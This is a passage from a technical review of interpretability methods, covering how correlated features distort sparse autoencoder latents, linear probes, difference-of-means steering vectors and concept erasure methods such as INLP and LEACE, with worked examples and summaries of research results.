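Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately simple. Their autoencoder uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct, whereas a language model can learn separate weights for writing and reading a feature. They also lack a complete theory of when helpful interference dominates. They found the same groups and the circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far, a task similar to the autoencoder's.

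Such shapes can also arise because a network needs them for its calculations. The researchers trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction between pairs of American cities. The inputs were uncorrelated in both tasks, yet the first network arranged its numbers in circles and the second arranged its cities in a map. These networks needed the sines, cosines and coordinates to calculate their answers. When the researchers kept only the directions for these values, accuracy stayed at 93 to 94%. Removing those directions reduced it to 22% for the cities and 3% for the sums. The months of the year might form a circle in a language model because of correlations in the data, because the model uses the circle in its calculations, or both.

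### When is a circle one feature?

Activations that vary in two dimensions might contain two ordinary features or one feature that is inherently two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues (2025), who studied the circles of days and months in language models, proposed a statistical criterion to tell these cases apart. If some rotation of the axes splits the coordinates into two parts that are either independent or never active together, the parts count as separate features. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

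Suppose one coordinate measures how formal a text is and the other how long it is. If these are independent, the points fill a rectangle and the plane contains two features. The plane also contains two features if the coordinates measure how strongly a text is in French and in Finnish, and no text is in both, so that every point lies on one of two perpendicular lines. When points are spread evenly around a circle, the coordinates are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both are non-zero almost everywhere. But they are uncorrelated, so a test based on correlation alone would wrongly treat the circle as two features.

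This criterion works less well when two features trade off only loosely. If anger and politeness are jointly normal with equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, they are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Rotating the axes by 45° gives two independent coordinates, the sum and the difference of anger and politeness. The criterion correctly counts two features, but it identifies these mixtures instead of anger and politeness themselves.

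The criterion can also miscount features in superposition, because it considers only splits along perpendicular axes. For example, twelve on-off features that never occur together can have twelve directions around a circle in one plane. No rotation divides that plane into two independent or mutually exclusive parts, so the criterion counts one two-dimensional feature instead of twelve one-dimensional ones.

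In reply to Engels and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues point out that the months in their own autoencoder are separate on-off features by construction, yet compression alone arranges them in a circle. They suggest checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. It does in the Wikipedia data, but modular addition has no correlations to match. Running this check on a language model requires representative training text, and a match would not show whether the model also uses the circle to calculate.

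### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Even if a network represents two correlated features along perpendicular directions, a sparse autoencoder may mix them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that this happens when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. A latent for one feature can then reduce the reconstruction error by including part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

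The simplest case has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a single latent. Suppose the latent is active exactly when the first feature is on. The autoencoder then has one reconstruction for inputs with that feature and another for inputs without it, and the error is lowest when each equals the average activation of its group. A constant vector, the decoder bias, supplies the average for inputs without the feature. The latent's own vector must therefore be the difference between the two averages:

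latent vector = d₁ + (q₁ − q₀) d₂

Here q₁ is the probability that the second feature is on when the first is on, and q₀ is the probability that it is on when the first is off. The latent's direction is a difference of means, with the same contamination that affects steering vectors. The table uses the probabilities from Chanin and colleagues' experiments, in which the first feature was on in 25% of inputs.

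| Relation between the features | q₁ | q₀ | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | d₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | d₁ + 0.1 d₂ |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | d₁ − 0.1 d₂ |
| Second occurs only with the first | 0.2 | 0 | d₁ + 0.2 d₂ |

The correlations in the second and third rows are only about 0.13 and −0.11, so even a weak dependence can contaminate the latent. In the last row, mixing in the second feature lowers the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.04.

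The trained autoencoders matched these predictions in sign. With independent features, the latent learned only the first feature, and the decoder bias included 0.2 of the second. In the last case, the second feature's share of the latent was about a quarter of the first's, slightly more than calculated. This is probably because the encoder weights also included the second feature, which made the latent activate more strongly when both features were on.

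A stronger penalty on latent activity removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. With these features, including the second one makes the latent active on some inputs that contain only that feature, which the penalty discourages. The latent doesn't become active more often if the second feature's component is negative, or if it is positive but the second feature occurs only with the first. In the two cases of ordinary correlation, giving the autoencoder a second latent removed the mixing completely.

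Hedging can make two features that are only weakly negatively correlated in the data look as if the network represents them in opposing directions. Suppose the network represents anger and politeness along perpendicular directions, but a narrow dictionary has a latent only for anger. If the two features are negatively correlated, that latent's vector points partly away from politeness. Steering with it would lower the activation along the politeness direction, while steering with the network's own anger direction would not.

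### Hedging in language models

Researchers can't compare a latent with the true feature in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They took a trained autoencoder and continued training two versions of it for the same length of time, one with 64 added latents and one without. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. Their "hedging degree" is how much the old latents' vectors differ between the two versions along the new latents' directions, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions.

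The experiments tested autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and there were also tests on a small Llama model. Hedging was far greater in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never fell to zero. In one example, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

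The example fits the theory well, but the random directions are a lenient control. Two versions of an autoencoder probably differ most along directions in which activations vary a lot, and new latents also lie along such directions. The hedging degree could therefore be positive even if no features were mixed. Comparing the old latents with latents for unrelated features would be a stricter test. The steep decline with width is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence of mixing.

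### Feature absorption

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens another problem, feature absorption. It arises when one feature implies another, as "New York" implies "American city". A latent that seems to respond to all American cities may not activate on New York, where a more specific latent activates instead.

Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to the pressure to keep few latents active. Suppose the general feature is on in 25% of inputs, and the specific one is on in a fifth of those, or 5% of all inputs. An autoencoder with one clean latent for each feature averages 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. If the specific latent's vector is instead d₁ + d₂, it reconstructs both features by itself, and the general latent can stay off whenever the specific one is on. The average is then 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so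 a penalty on the number of active latents favours the second.

Absorption turns a positive dependence between features into mutual exclusion between their latents. In this example, the features "New York" and "American city" have a correlation of +0.40, because "New York" never occurs without "American city". Their latents are never active together and have a correlation of −0.11. A researcher who read the latents as features would wrongly conclude that the two features never occur together. The co-activation of latents is therefore unreliable evidence about the pairs of features most closely related in meaning.

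In hedging, the second feature appears both in the weights that activate the latent and in the vector the latent adds. In absorption, the general latent still adds the correct vector, but the weights that activate it include a negative amount of the specific feature, so the latent turns off when that feature is present.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. A general latent in the smallest group must therefore still fire on New York, even if a specific latent outside the group also represents it. But the smallest group is a narrow autoencoder, so it suffers from hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated features together.

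Chanin and colleagues address this problem by weighting the groups' reconstruction errors differently. For related features, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the weights that activate the general latent, and absorption subtracts some, so the two effects can cancel. In a test with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect latents. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

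The researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 latents in five nested groups. They gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which balances two errors but doesn't remove their shared cause. This version did better than both a standard and an ordinary matryoshka autoencoder on several benchmarks, including one for how well single latents detect concepts. Scores on a benchmark for removing unwanted concepts improved with higher weights instead, which the researchers couldn't explain.

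### Tests with known correlations

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a dictionary should replace specific features with a general one. They use "absorption" for this replacement, which is almost the reverse of the case above, where the specific latent takes over the general feature. In their model, each active child feature adds a shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length α. If k children are active, using one latent for each costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the parent costs λ for one latent plus an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

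λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, merging the children becomes worthwhile at a penalty of 1 when two are active together and 0.625 when five are. This threshold falls as more children are active together.

A numerical check agreed with the formula in all 30 settings, but it compared the same losses used to derive the formula. Training autoencoders on the artificial data is a better test, and the switch occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept the parent together with separate parts of the children, an arrangement that the simple loss comparison doesn't include.

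Zhang and colleagues examined autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, using word families from WordNet. In families they had not used to develop the measure, the balance between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. The pattern did not appear when family members were randomly substituted. They computed the parent direction differently in each layer, but fixed both methods before this test. Steering along the parent direction had the same median effect on words for the parent category as steering along a child direction, so the result concerns the family as a whole and doesn't identify a separate parent feature.

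Their argument against hedging as an explanation is weak. They describe hedging as a mismatch between the weights that activate a latent and the vector the latent adds, and report that the two are closely aligned, with a median cosine of 0.94. But according to Chanin and colleagues, hedging changes both in the same way, so it would produce close alignment.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Random correlations also link the features. Among autoencoders with 4,096 latents, the best type, a matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached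 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available along linear directions, but the autoencoders failed to isolate it.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations, most autoencoders explained more of the variance in the activations but detected individual features slightly less well, as hedging predicts. A lower reconstruction error can therefore accompany worse latents. The effect was small, and the researchers suspect that overlapping directions and the trees had more influence.

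The correlations in this test were also weak. The researchers' description of how they generated them implies a correlation of about 0.05 for a typical pair in the standard version, before the steps that turn each feature on or off. Even at the highest setting, a safeguard that rescales the whole correlation matrix would keep this figure below about 0.08. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pairs such as anger and politeness, if their correlation is closer to −0.5.

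Sparse autoencoders can also fail for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from sparse sums of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, while the fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Heavy overlap between directions may be enough to cause such failures. To show that correlated features caused a poor dictionary, a researcher would need to train the same autoencoder on data with the same directions and frequencies but independent features. They would then need to repeat the comparison with pairs of features correlated as strongly as real concepts are.

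## What does a probe learn when its concept is correlated with another?

Correlated features cause problems for probes as well as for sparse autoencoders, because a label for anger also partly labels everything else angry letters have in common, such as rudeness. How much the probe picks up these other features depends on how a researcher computes its weights.

### Reading weights and writing directions

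Suppose an activation has only two entries, and a network stores two features in them as

x = (f₁ + f₂, f₂)

The feature directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) recover the first feature exactly, because (f₁ + f₂) − f₂ = f₁.

Using these weights as a steering vector changes the activation to (f₁ + f₂ + 1, f₂ − 1). The second entry shows that f₂ has fallen by 1, so f₁ must have risen by 2 to account for the first entry. Steering with the weights of a perfect probe therefore lowers f₂ as it raises f₁, even though the two features may be completely independent in the data. The probe's output rises by 2 but doesn't reflect the drop in f₂, because it depends only on f₁. Steering with d₁ instead would raise f₁ by 1 and leave f₂ unchanged.

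In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second contains none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal could cut the wrong tissue.

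In a second example, the two conditions differ only in the first sensor, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The best classifier then gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92. A classifier's weights have to both amplify the signal and cancel interference, and one can't tell from a single weight which of the two it does.

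Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for getting from reading weights to a writing direction, which they call an activation pattern. For a single probe with score s, it is

pattern = Cov(x, s) / Var(s)

In the two-entry example, with independent features of variance 1, the score f₁ has covariance 1 with the first entry and 0 with the second. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which is correct. But if the features have covariance c, the pattern becomes (1 + c, c), or d₁ + c d₂. The formula gives the average change in the activation as the score rises by 1 across the inputs, including the part due to any change in f₂ that usually comes with it.

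*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the formula to magnetic recordings of brain activity. It uses only the magnitudes of the resulting patterns, because correlations between sources can affect the signs. In the example, taking magnitudes would hide the sign of the second entry but would not remove the entry. The full version of the formula converts several probes at once. Given exact probes for both features, it recovers d₁ and d₂ even when the features are correlated, but this requires knowing about the second feature.

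### What a difference of means contains

A difference of means doesn't require any weights to be fitted, but correlated features affect it in the same way. The previous section's formula for a hedged latent is a special case. In general, each feature direction enters in proportion to how much that feature's average strength differs between the groups:

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Δ₁ d₁ + Δ₂ d₂ + …

where Δᵢ is that difference for feature i. If the labelled feature differs by 1 and only one other feature differs, by β, this is

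μ⁺ − μ⁻ = d₁ + β d₂

Suppose 20% of angry letters are polite, compared with 60% of calm ones. If both features are on-off, β is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the anger vector includes −0.4 times the politeness direction. When the labels exactly match an on-off feature f₁, β equals Cov(f₁, f₂) / Var(f₁). If f₁ and f₂ have equal variances, β is their correlation.

The table shows what each choice of vector does in the two-entry example.

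| Vector added to (f₁ + f₂, f₂) | Entries | Change in f₁ | Change in f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading weights | (1, −1) | +2 | −1 |
| Feature direction d₁ | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Difference of means, β = 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 |
| Difference of means, β = −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |

The last vector is half the exact reading weights, so it is a perfect probe for f₁, but steering with it lowers f₂.

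Many weakly correlated features can distort the difference of means as much as one strongly correlated feature. Suppose the intended concept contributes a component of length 1, and 100 other features each differ by only 0.1 between the groups. If these features' directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the intended direction, together they add a component of length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, equal to the intended one. The cosine between the difference of means and the intended direction is then only 0.71, although any one of these features alone would barely lower it.

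### What fitting adds

A probe with fitted weights cancels interference, as in the heartbeat example, but it can also rely on a correlate as extra evidence. Suppose anger and politeness each have variance 1, a correlation of −0.5 and perpendicular directions. The activation records politeness exactly, but its record of anger contains noise with a variance of 1. The linear probe that predicts anger with the smallest squared error is

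0.43 s₁ − 0.29 s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the projections of the activation onto the anger and politeness directions. So politeness gets two thirds as much weight as anger.

This probe explains 57% of the variance in anger, while the best probe that ignores politeness explains 50%. On new texts in which the two features are independent, the first figure falls to 41% and the second is still 50%. A test on held-out letters from the original collection would favour the probe that generalises worse. (A later section covers experiments that raise the correlation between concepts step by step.)

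### When the correlate changes sign

Truth probes show how much this matters in real language models. Critics had pointed out that one earlier truth probe failed on statements containing the word "not", which raised the suspicion that such probes detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how probable the text is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction.

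Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave it.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with text probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]." | 0.85 |
| The same statements with "not" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]." | 0.95 |
| The same statements with "not" | −0.89 |

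After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability is therefore positive in the dataset without "not" and negative in the otherwise identical dataset with it.

The formula for a difference of means predicts what this does to the vectors. The city statements give d₁ + β d₂ and their negations give d₁ − β d₂, where d₁ is the truth direction and d₂ the direction of a correlate that reverses. If these are perpendicular, of equal length, and β has the same size in both datasets, the cosine between the two vectors is

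(1 − β²) / (1 + β²)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is close to −1 when the correlate dominates, 0 when it is as strong as truth, and close to 1 when it is weak. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in the 13-billion-parameter model. The directions separating true from false for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular in middle layers, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlate may be something like "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Finding two perpendicular "truth directions" is therefore not evidence that a model has two separate notions of truth.

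Training on statements and their opposites should cancel most of β, and it improved transfer to other datasets. For the city statements, most of the gain came from better accuracy on negated translations. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the two larger models. A probe that detected only probable text could not be this accurate on every dataset. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims but ended in a likely or unlikely word. Those probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

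They also added the probe directions to the activations of false translations and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model was as confident as it was about true statements. With directions from the city statements, logistic regression (a standard way of fitting a probe) scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the difference of means scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. The difference of means did best in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered both models, four training sets, and shifts from false to true and from true to false.

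This fits the distinction between reading and writing, though it doesn't show that the difference of means represents only truth. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would make its own probe score an average false statement like an average true one. If both probes had measured truth exactly, both vectors would have added the same amount of it. Later layers must therefore respond to something in the difference of means that the fitted weights leave out, which could be a correlate of truth. The difference of means from likely and unlikely text unrelated to facts scored 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark think the correlation of 0.95 in the translations may explain this.

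Probe accuracy also predicted steering effects poorly. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on translations, but in the smaller model it reduced the effect of steering with the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

### Which of two confounded features does a probe follow?

A forum post from August 2026 describes experiments on the extreme case, in which two features always occur together in the training data. For example, the experimenter trained classifiers to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned language and one that had learned code would give opposite answers on these texts. The tests covered 37 features, from writing in capitals to lying, in 663 pairs. Most used the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, on passages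 that another model had written to specification.

The experimenter compared linear probes, trained on activations averaged over the passage, with fine-tuning, which trains the whole model to give the label. For both methods, a single "strength" score per feature, similar to a chess rating, was enough to predict most results. The feature with the higher score won in 96.5% of held-out pairs for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning.

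A short calculation explains the result for probes. Let u be the shift in the average activation from English to Spanish, and v the shift from prose to code. A difference of means on the training data is u + v. Relative to the midpoint between the two training groups, Spanish prose lies at (u − v)/2, so its score is

(u + v)·(u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2

A positive score means the probe classifies the text as Spanish code. The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the average activation further, regardless of the angle between the two shifts. The measured strengths of the probes closely tracked the size of these shifts, but the strengths for fine-tuning tracked them much less well.

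| | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the intended feature in the prompt | Hardly any effect | Usually moves the classifier towards it |
| Making the losing feature more intense in the text | Multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.25 | Multiplies them by about 40 |
| Reversing the pairing (English code against Spanish prose) | Rarely changes the winner | Changes the winner for some pairs |

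Even a factor of 40 made no difference in many of the contests, because they were so lopsided. Fine-tuning followed mood when the experimenter contrasted confident, happy texts with hedged, sad ones, but it followed confidence when the confident texts were sad and the hedged ones happy.

Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. Part of this weakness may come from averaging over the passage, because Spanish changes every token while a lie may show in only a few. If examples of a model lying also differ in language, format or tone, a probe trained on them will probably learn that difference instead.

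The results deserve some caution because an AI system ran most of the experiments under the experimenter's direction, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenter thought the overall account had about an 80% chance of being right, but that at least one conclusion was more likely than not wrong. The finding about probes is the most credible, because it follows from the algebra and because the ranking of features was nearly the same in four other models.

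### Entangled concept vectors

Researchers who study image classifiers call the same problem entanglement. Their usual tool is the concept activation vector, typically the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with a concept from images without it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call one concept's vector entangled with a second concept if every activation with the second concept scores higher along that vector than every activation without it. Because this definition is strict, in practice they compared average cosines between vectors.

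In one experiment, researchers trained networks on three versions of an artificial dataset of coloured, textured shapes. When every combination was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When triangles were the only red shapes, their cosine similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle only occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept's vector.

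Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network's representation encodes the exclusion, so that its "red" vector also means "not blue" and "not green". But the method used to compute the vectors could also produce negative cosines. If every image had exactly one of three equally common colours, subtracting the average of the other two from the average for red would amount to centring. As noted earlier, centring gives three perpendicular directions of equal length pairwise cosines of −0.5.

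Entanglement also distorts tests of which concepts a network uses. One common test moves the activation slightly along a concept vector and counts how often the output for a class rises. Nicolson and colleagues applied it to the class "striped triangles". When the concepts were not associated, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high too. The network still classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour, so it didn't need red to recognise them. The simpler explanation is that the "red" vector partly pointed towards "triangle", though the network might also have given red a little weight.

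In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) proposes the angle between two probes as a warning sign that a model relies on the wrong feature. He fine-tuned two small language models to classify sentiment. In the training data, up to 99% of negative texts were in capitals and up to 99% of positive texts were in lower case. At 99%, one model's accuracy on ordinary text was 49%, no better than guessing, and the cosine between its sentiment and capitalisation probes was 0.28.

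However, a model could still depend on a misleading cue when the cosine was small. When the cue was a speaker label at the start of the text, the cosine was below 0.01, but the same model still lost 30 points of accuracy without the cue. That was twice its loss in a third setting, where the cue was the number of words two sentences shared and the cosine was about 0.1 to 0.15. A penalty on the overlap between probes improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where Singh reports a clear benefit. Each result comes from a single training run, so gains this uniform need replication.

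### Making concept vectors perpendicular

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in pictures of men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used a method equivalent to a difference of means and found that it gives such concepts similar vectors. They then adjusted the vectors for all 40 labelled attributes together, penalizing every pair that was not perpendicular.

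With a moderate weight on the penalty, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and still ranked images with a concept above images without it about as well as before. With a very large weight, this ability collapsed. A weakness of the ranking test is that its photographs have the same correlations as the training data, so a necktie vector that partly detects men will still score well.

The steering test is more informative. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original necktie vector inside a network that generates faces, the pictures gained moustaches and glasses as well as a necktie. The adjusted vector added a necktie with much less change to anything else. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each side effect occurred. In a separate test on a classifier with a known shortcut, removing the adjusted vector harmed accuracy on ordinary images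 less than removing the original one.

The method assumes that the network's directions are perpendicular. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt this, because in small networks, words that occur together have overlapping directions. Even if the assumption holds, a set of vectors can be perpendicular without matching the network's directions.

Suppose half the people in a collection are men, and 97% of those with a necktie are men, compared with 47% of the others. Let d₁ be the true direction for "necktie" and d₂ the true direction for "man". The difference of means for "necktie" is then about d₁ + 0.5 d₂. About 10% of the men wear a necktie and almost none of the women do, so the difference of means for "man" is about d₂ + 0.1 d₁. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and an orthogonality penalty turns both vectors by the same angle until they are perpendicular too, each ends up about 10° from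 its true direction. The necktie vector still has a component of 0.18 along d₂, and the vector for "man" now has a component of −0.18 along d₁. This adjustment recovers both directions only if the two vectors started equally far from them.

### Dividing up the variance

An alternative to correcting the vectors is to measure how much each concept contributes to a layer after accounting for the others. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of labelled concepts, the outcome that the network predicts, and an unexplained remainder. The method first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with the activations. Within each combination, it credits the strongest concept with all the variance that concept can explain, then credits each subsequent concept with the additional variance it explains.

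ICON clearly improves on separate probes when a correlated concept has no effect of its own. Rane and colleagues tested a skin-cancer classifier for reliance on an artificial microscope border that it had never seen in training. As they raised the correlation between the border and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe gave the border rose to as much as 12%, while the importance ICON gave it stayed below 1%. When they trained other classifiers to rely on the border, its share of the final-layer variance attributed to all listed concepts rose to 43%.

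Rane and colleagues trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from other people using brain scans, and it reached 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to sex, while separate probes also detected drinking and several health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, which supports ICON's attribution.

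ICON assigns the variance shared by correlated concepts to the strongest one, so it doesn't isolate each concept's unique contribution. Rane and colleagues state that shared variance can't be assigned uniquely, and that they chose this convention to reduce false alarms. The convention can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two concepts of variance 1 have a correlation of 0.6, and an activation equals c₁ + 0.9 c₂. The network uses them almost equally, but ICON assigns 82% of the variance to the first and 18% to the second. If the weights were 0.9 and 1 instead, the shares would be reversed.

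ICON also assumes that the concepts are encoded linearly and that the list includes those that matter. A large unexplained remainder would show that something is missing, but a missing concept that correlates with a listed one could inflate the listed concept's share instead of adding to the remainder.

### When two labels never come apart

All these remedies need examples in which one concept occurs without the other. Suppose two features have the same strength f on every labelled input. The part of the activation that depends on them is

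f d₁ + f d₂ = f (d₁ + d₂)

For any vector u, the directions d₁ + u and d₂ − u have the same sum as d₁ and d₂, so they fit the data equally well. No calculation on these activations can determine which part belongs to which feature. A penalty can make the two vectors perpendicular, and a convention can assign the whole sum to one concept, but the split then comes from the method rather than the network. Steering doesn't settle it either, unless someone can recognise an output that has one property and not the other. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a problem of this kind, since their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate "true" from "commonly believed".

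One additional kind of example can be enough to separate two correlated features. With Spanish code, English prose and English code, the difference between Spanish code and English code gives the direction for language, and the difference between English code and English prose gives the direction for code. This assumes that the effects of the two features add up, which Spanish prose would test. In the forum experiments, adding a third group with the intended labels led the probe to classify the fourth correctly in 69% of pairs, but this failed consistently when the unintended feature was much stronger.

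When two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, a probe can still separate their directions, but it needs more examples. If the correlation is r, it needs about 1/(1 − r²) times as many examples to estimate the directions as precisely as it would for uncorrelated features. That is a third more for a correlation of −0.5, and about 50 times as many for −0.99.

If the strengths of several concepts always have the same sum, the data cannot determine their individual directions, even if no two of the concepts always occur together. For example, if the strengths of English, French and Finnish add to 1 on every input, adding the same vector u to all three directions adds u to every activation. Subtracting u from the constant baseline cancels this change, so the new directions fit the data equally well. The data therefore determine only differences between the directions, such as English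 minus French. A researcher cannot find a direction for English alone, however many texts of this kind are available.

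## Can one concept be removed without removing its correlates?

Researchers also delete concepts from activations, a procedure called concept erasure. They do this to stop a network from using a concept, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession, or to find out whether the network uses the concept. If a model predicts text much worse without information about anger, it presumably relied on that information. But this inference holds only if the edit removed nothing else, which is hard to ensure when anger correlates with other features.

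### From repeated projection to a single edit

An early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the concept and removes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights. A new probe can often still detect the concept in what remains, so the researcher repeats the process, deleting more of the activation each round, until probes do no better than guessing.

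Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this loop with one calculation. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept. For an on-off concept, this means that the average activation is the same with and without it. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance. For a single concept, the formula simplifies to

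x′ = x − p (s − E[s])

where s is the score of the best linear probe and p = Cov(x, s) / Var(s) is the activation pattern from the previous section. LEACE therefore reads the concept with fitted weights but subtracts it along a writing direction, while INLP uses the weights for both.

The choice between INLP and LEACE can change what an experiment finds. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, in 18 categories, from single layers of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but probes could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage to BERT's predictions was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

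### What erasure costs a correlated concept

Even a perfect eraser must take something from the concept's correlates. Suppose we erase concept A, and concept B has a correlation of ρ with it. If both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, we can write

B = ρA + R

where R is uncorrelated with A and has a variance of 1 − ρ². After erasure, any linear score t has zero covariance with A, so its covariance with B equals its covariance with R. The share of B's variance that t explains is therefore

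Cov(t, B)² / Var(t) = Cov(t, R)² / Var(t) ≤ Var(R) = 1 − ρ²

The last step uses the fact that a squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances. After erasure, a linear reader can explain at most 64% of B's variance if ρ = 0.6, 75% if ρ = −0.5, and 19% if ρ = 0.9. This limit applies to every eraser that brings the covariance to zero, however small its edit. A reader that explained half of B's variance before erasure might lose nothing at ρ = 0.6, because it was already below the 64% limit. The limit doesn't cover non-linear readers.

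Suppose an activation records anger and politeness exactly, as x = (A, B), with a correlation of −0.5. LEACE changes it to

x′ = (0, B + 0.5A)

The anger entry is now zero, but the politeness entry includes half of the anger value, so a very angry letter looks more polite than it is. LEACE has to add this term because politeness alone would still predict anger. If we only set the anger entry to zero, a linear probe could still explain 25% of the variance in anger.

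Removing a feature's own component is therefore a different goal from making the concept unpredictable. A researcher testing whether a network uses the anger direction would want to remove only that component, but preventing anyone from inferring anger also requires altering politeness.

With a fixed sum, erasing all the members but one erases the last one too. If A₁ + … + A_K = c, then after erasing the first K − 1 members,

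Cov(x′, A_K) = −Cov(x′, A₁) − … − Cov(x′, A_{K−1}) = 0

If every text in a collection is in English, French or Finnish, erasing English and French from the representations also prevents a linear probe from detecting Finnish, because the first two labels determine the third. Similarly, LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions from BERT's representations to erase 18 mutually exclusive parts of speech, because any 17 of the labels determine the last.

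If the K members are interchangeable and we erase k of them, a linear probe can explain at most 1 − k / ((K − 1)(K − k)) of the variance of any other member. Most of the drop in this limit comes from the last few erasures.

| Members erased from a set of 11 | Most that a linear reader can explain of another member |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 10 | 0% |

### Why removal with probes can destroy other features

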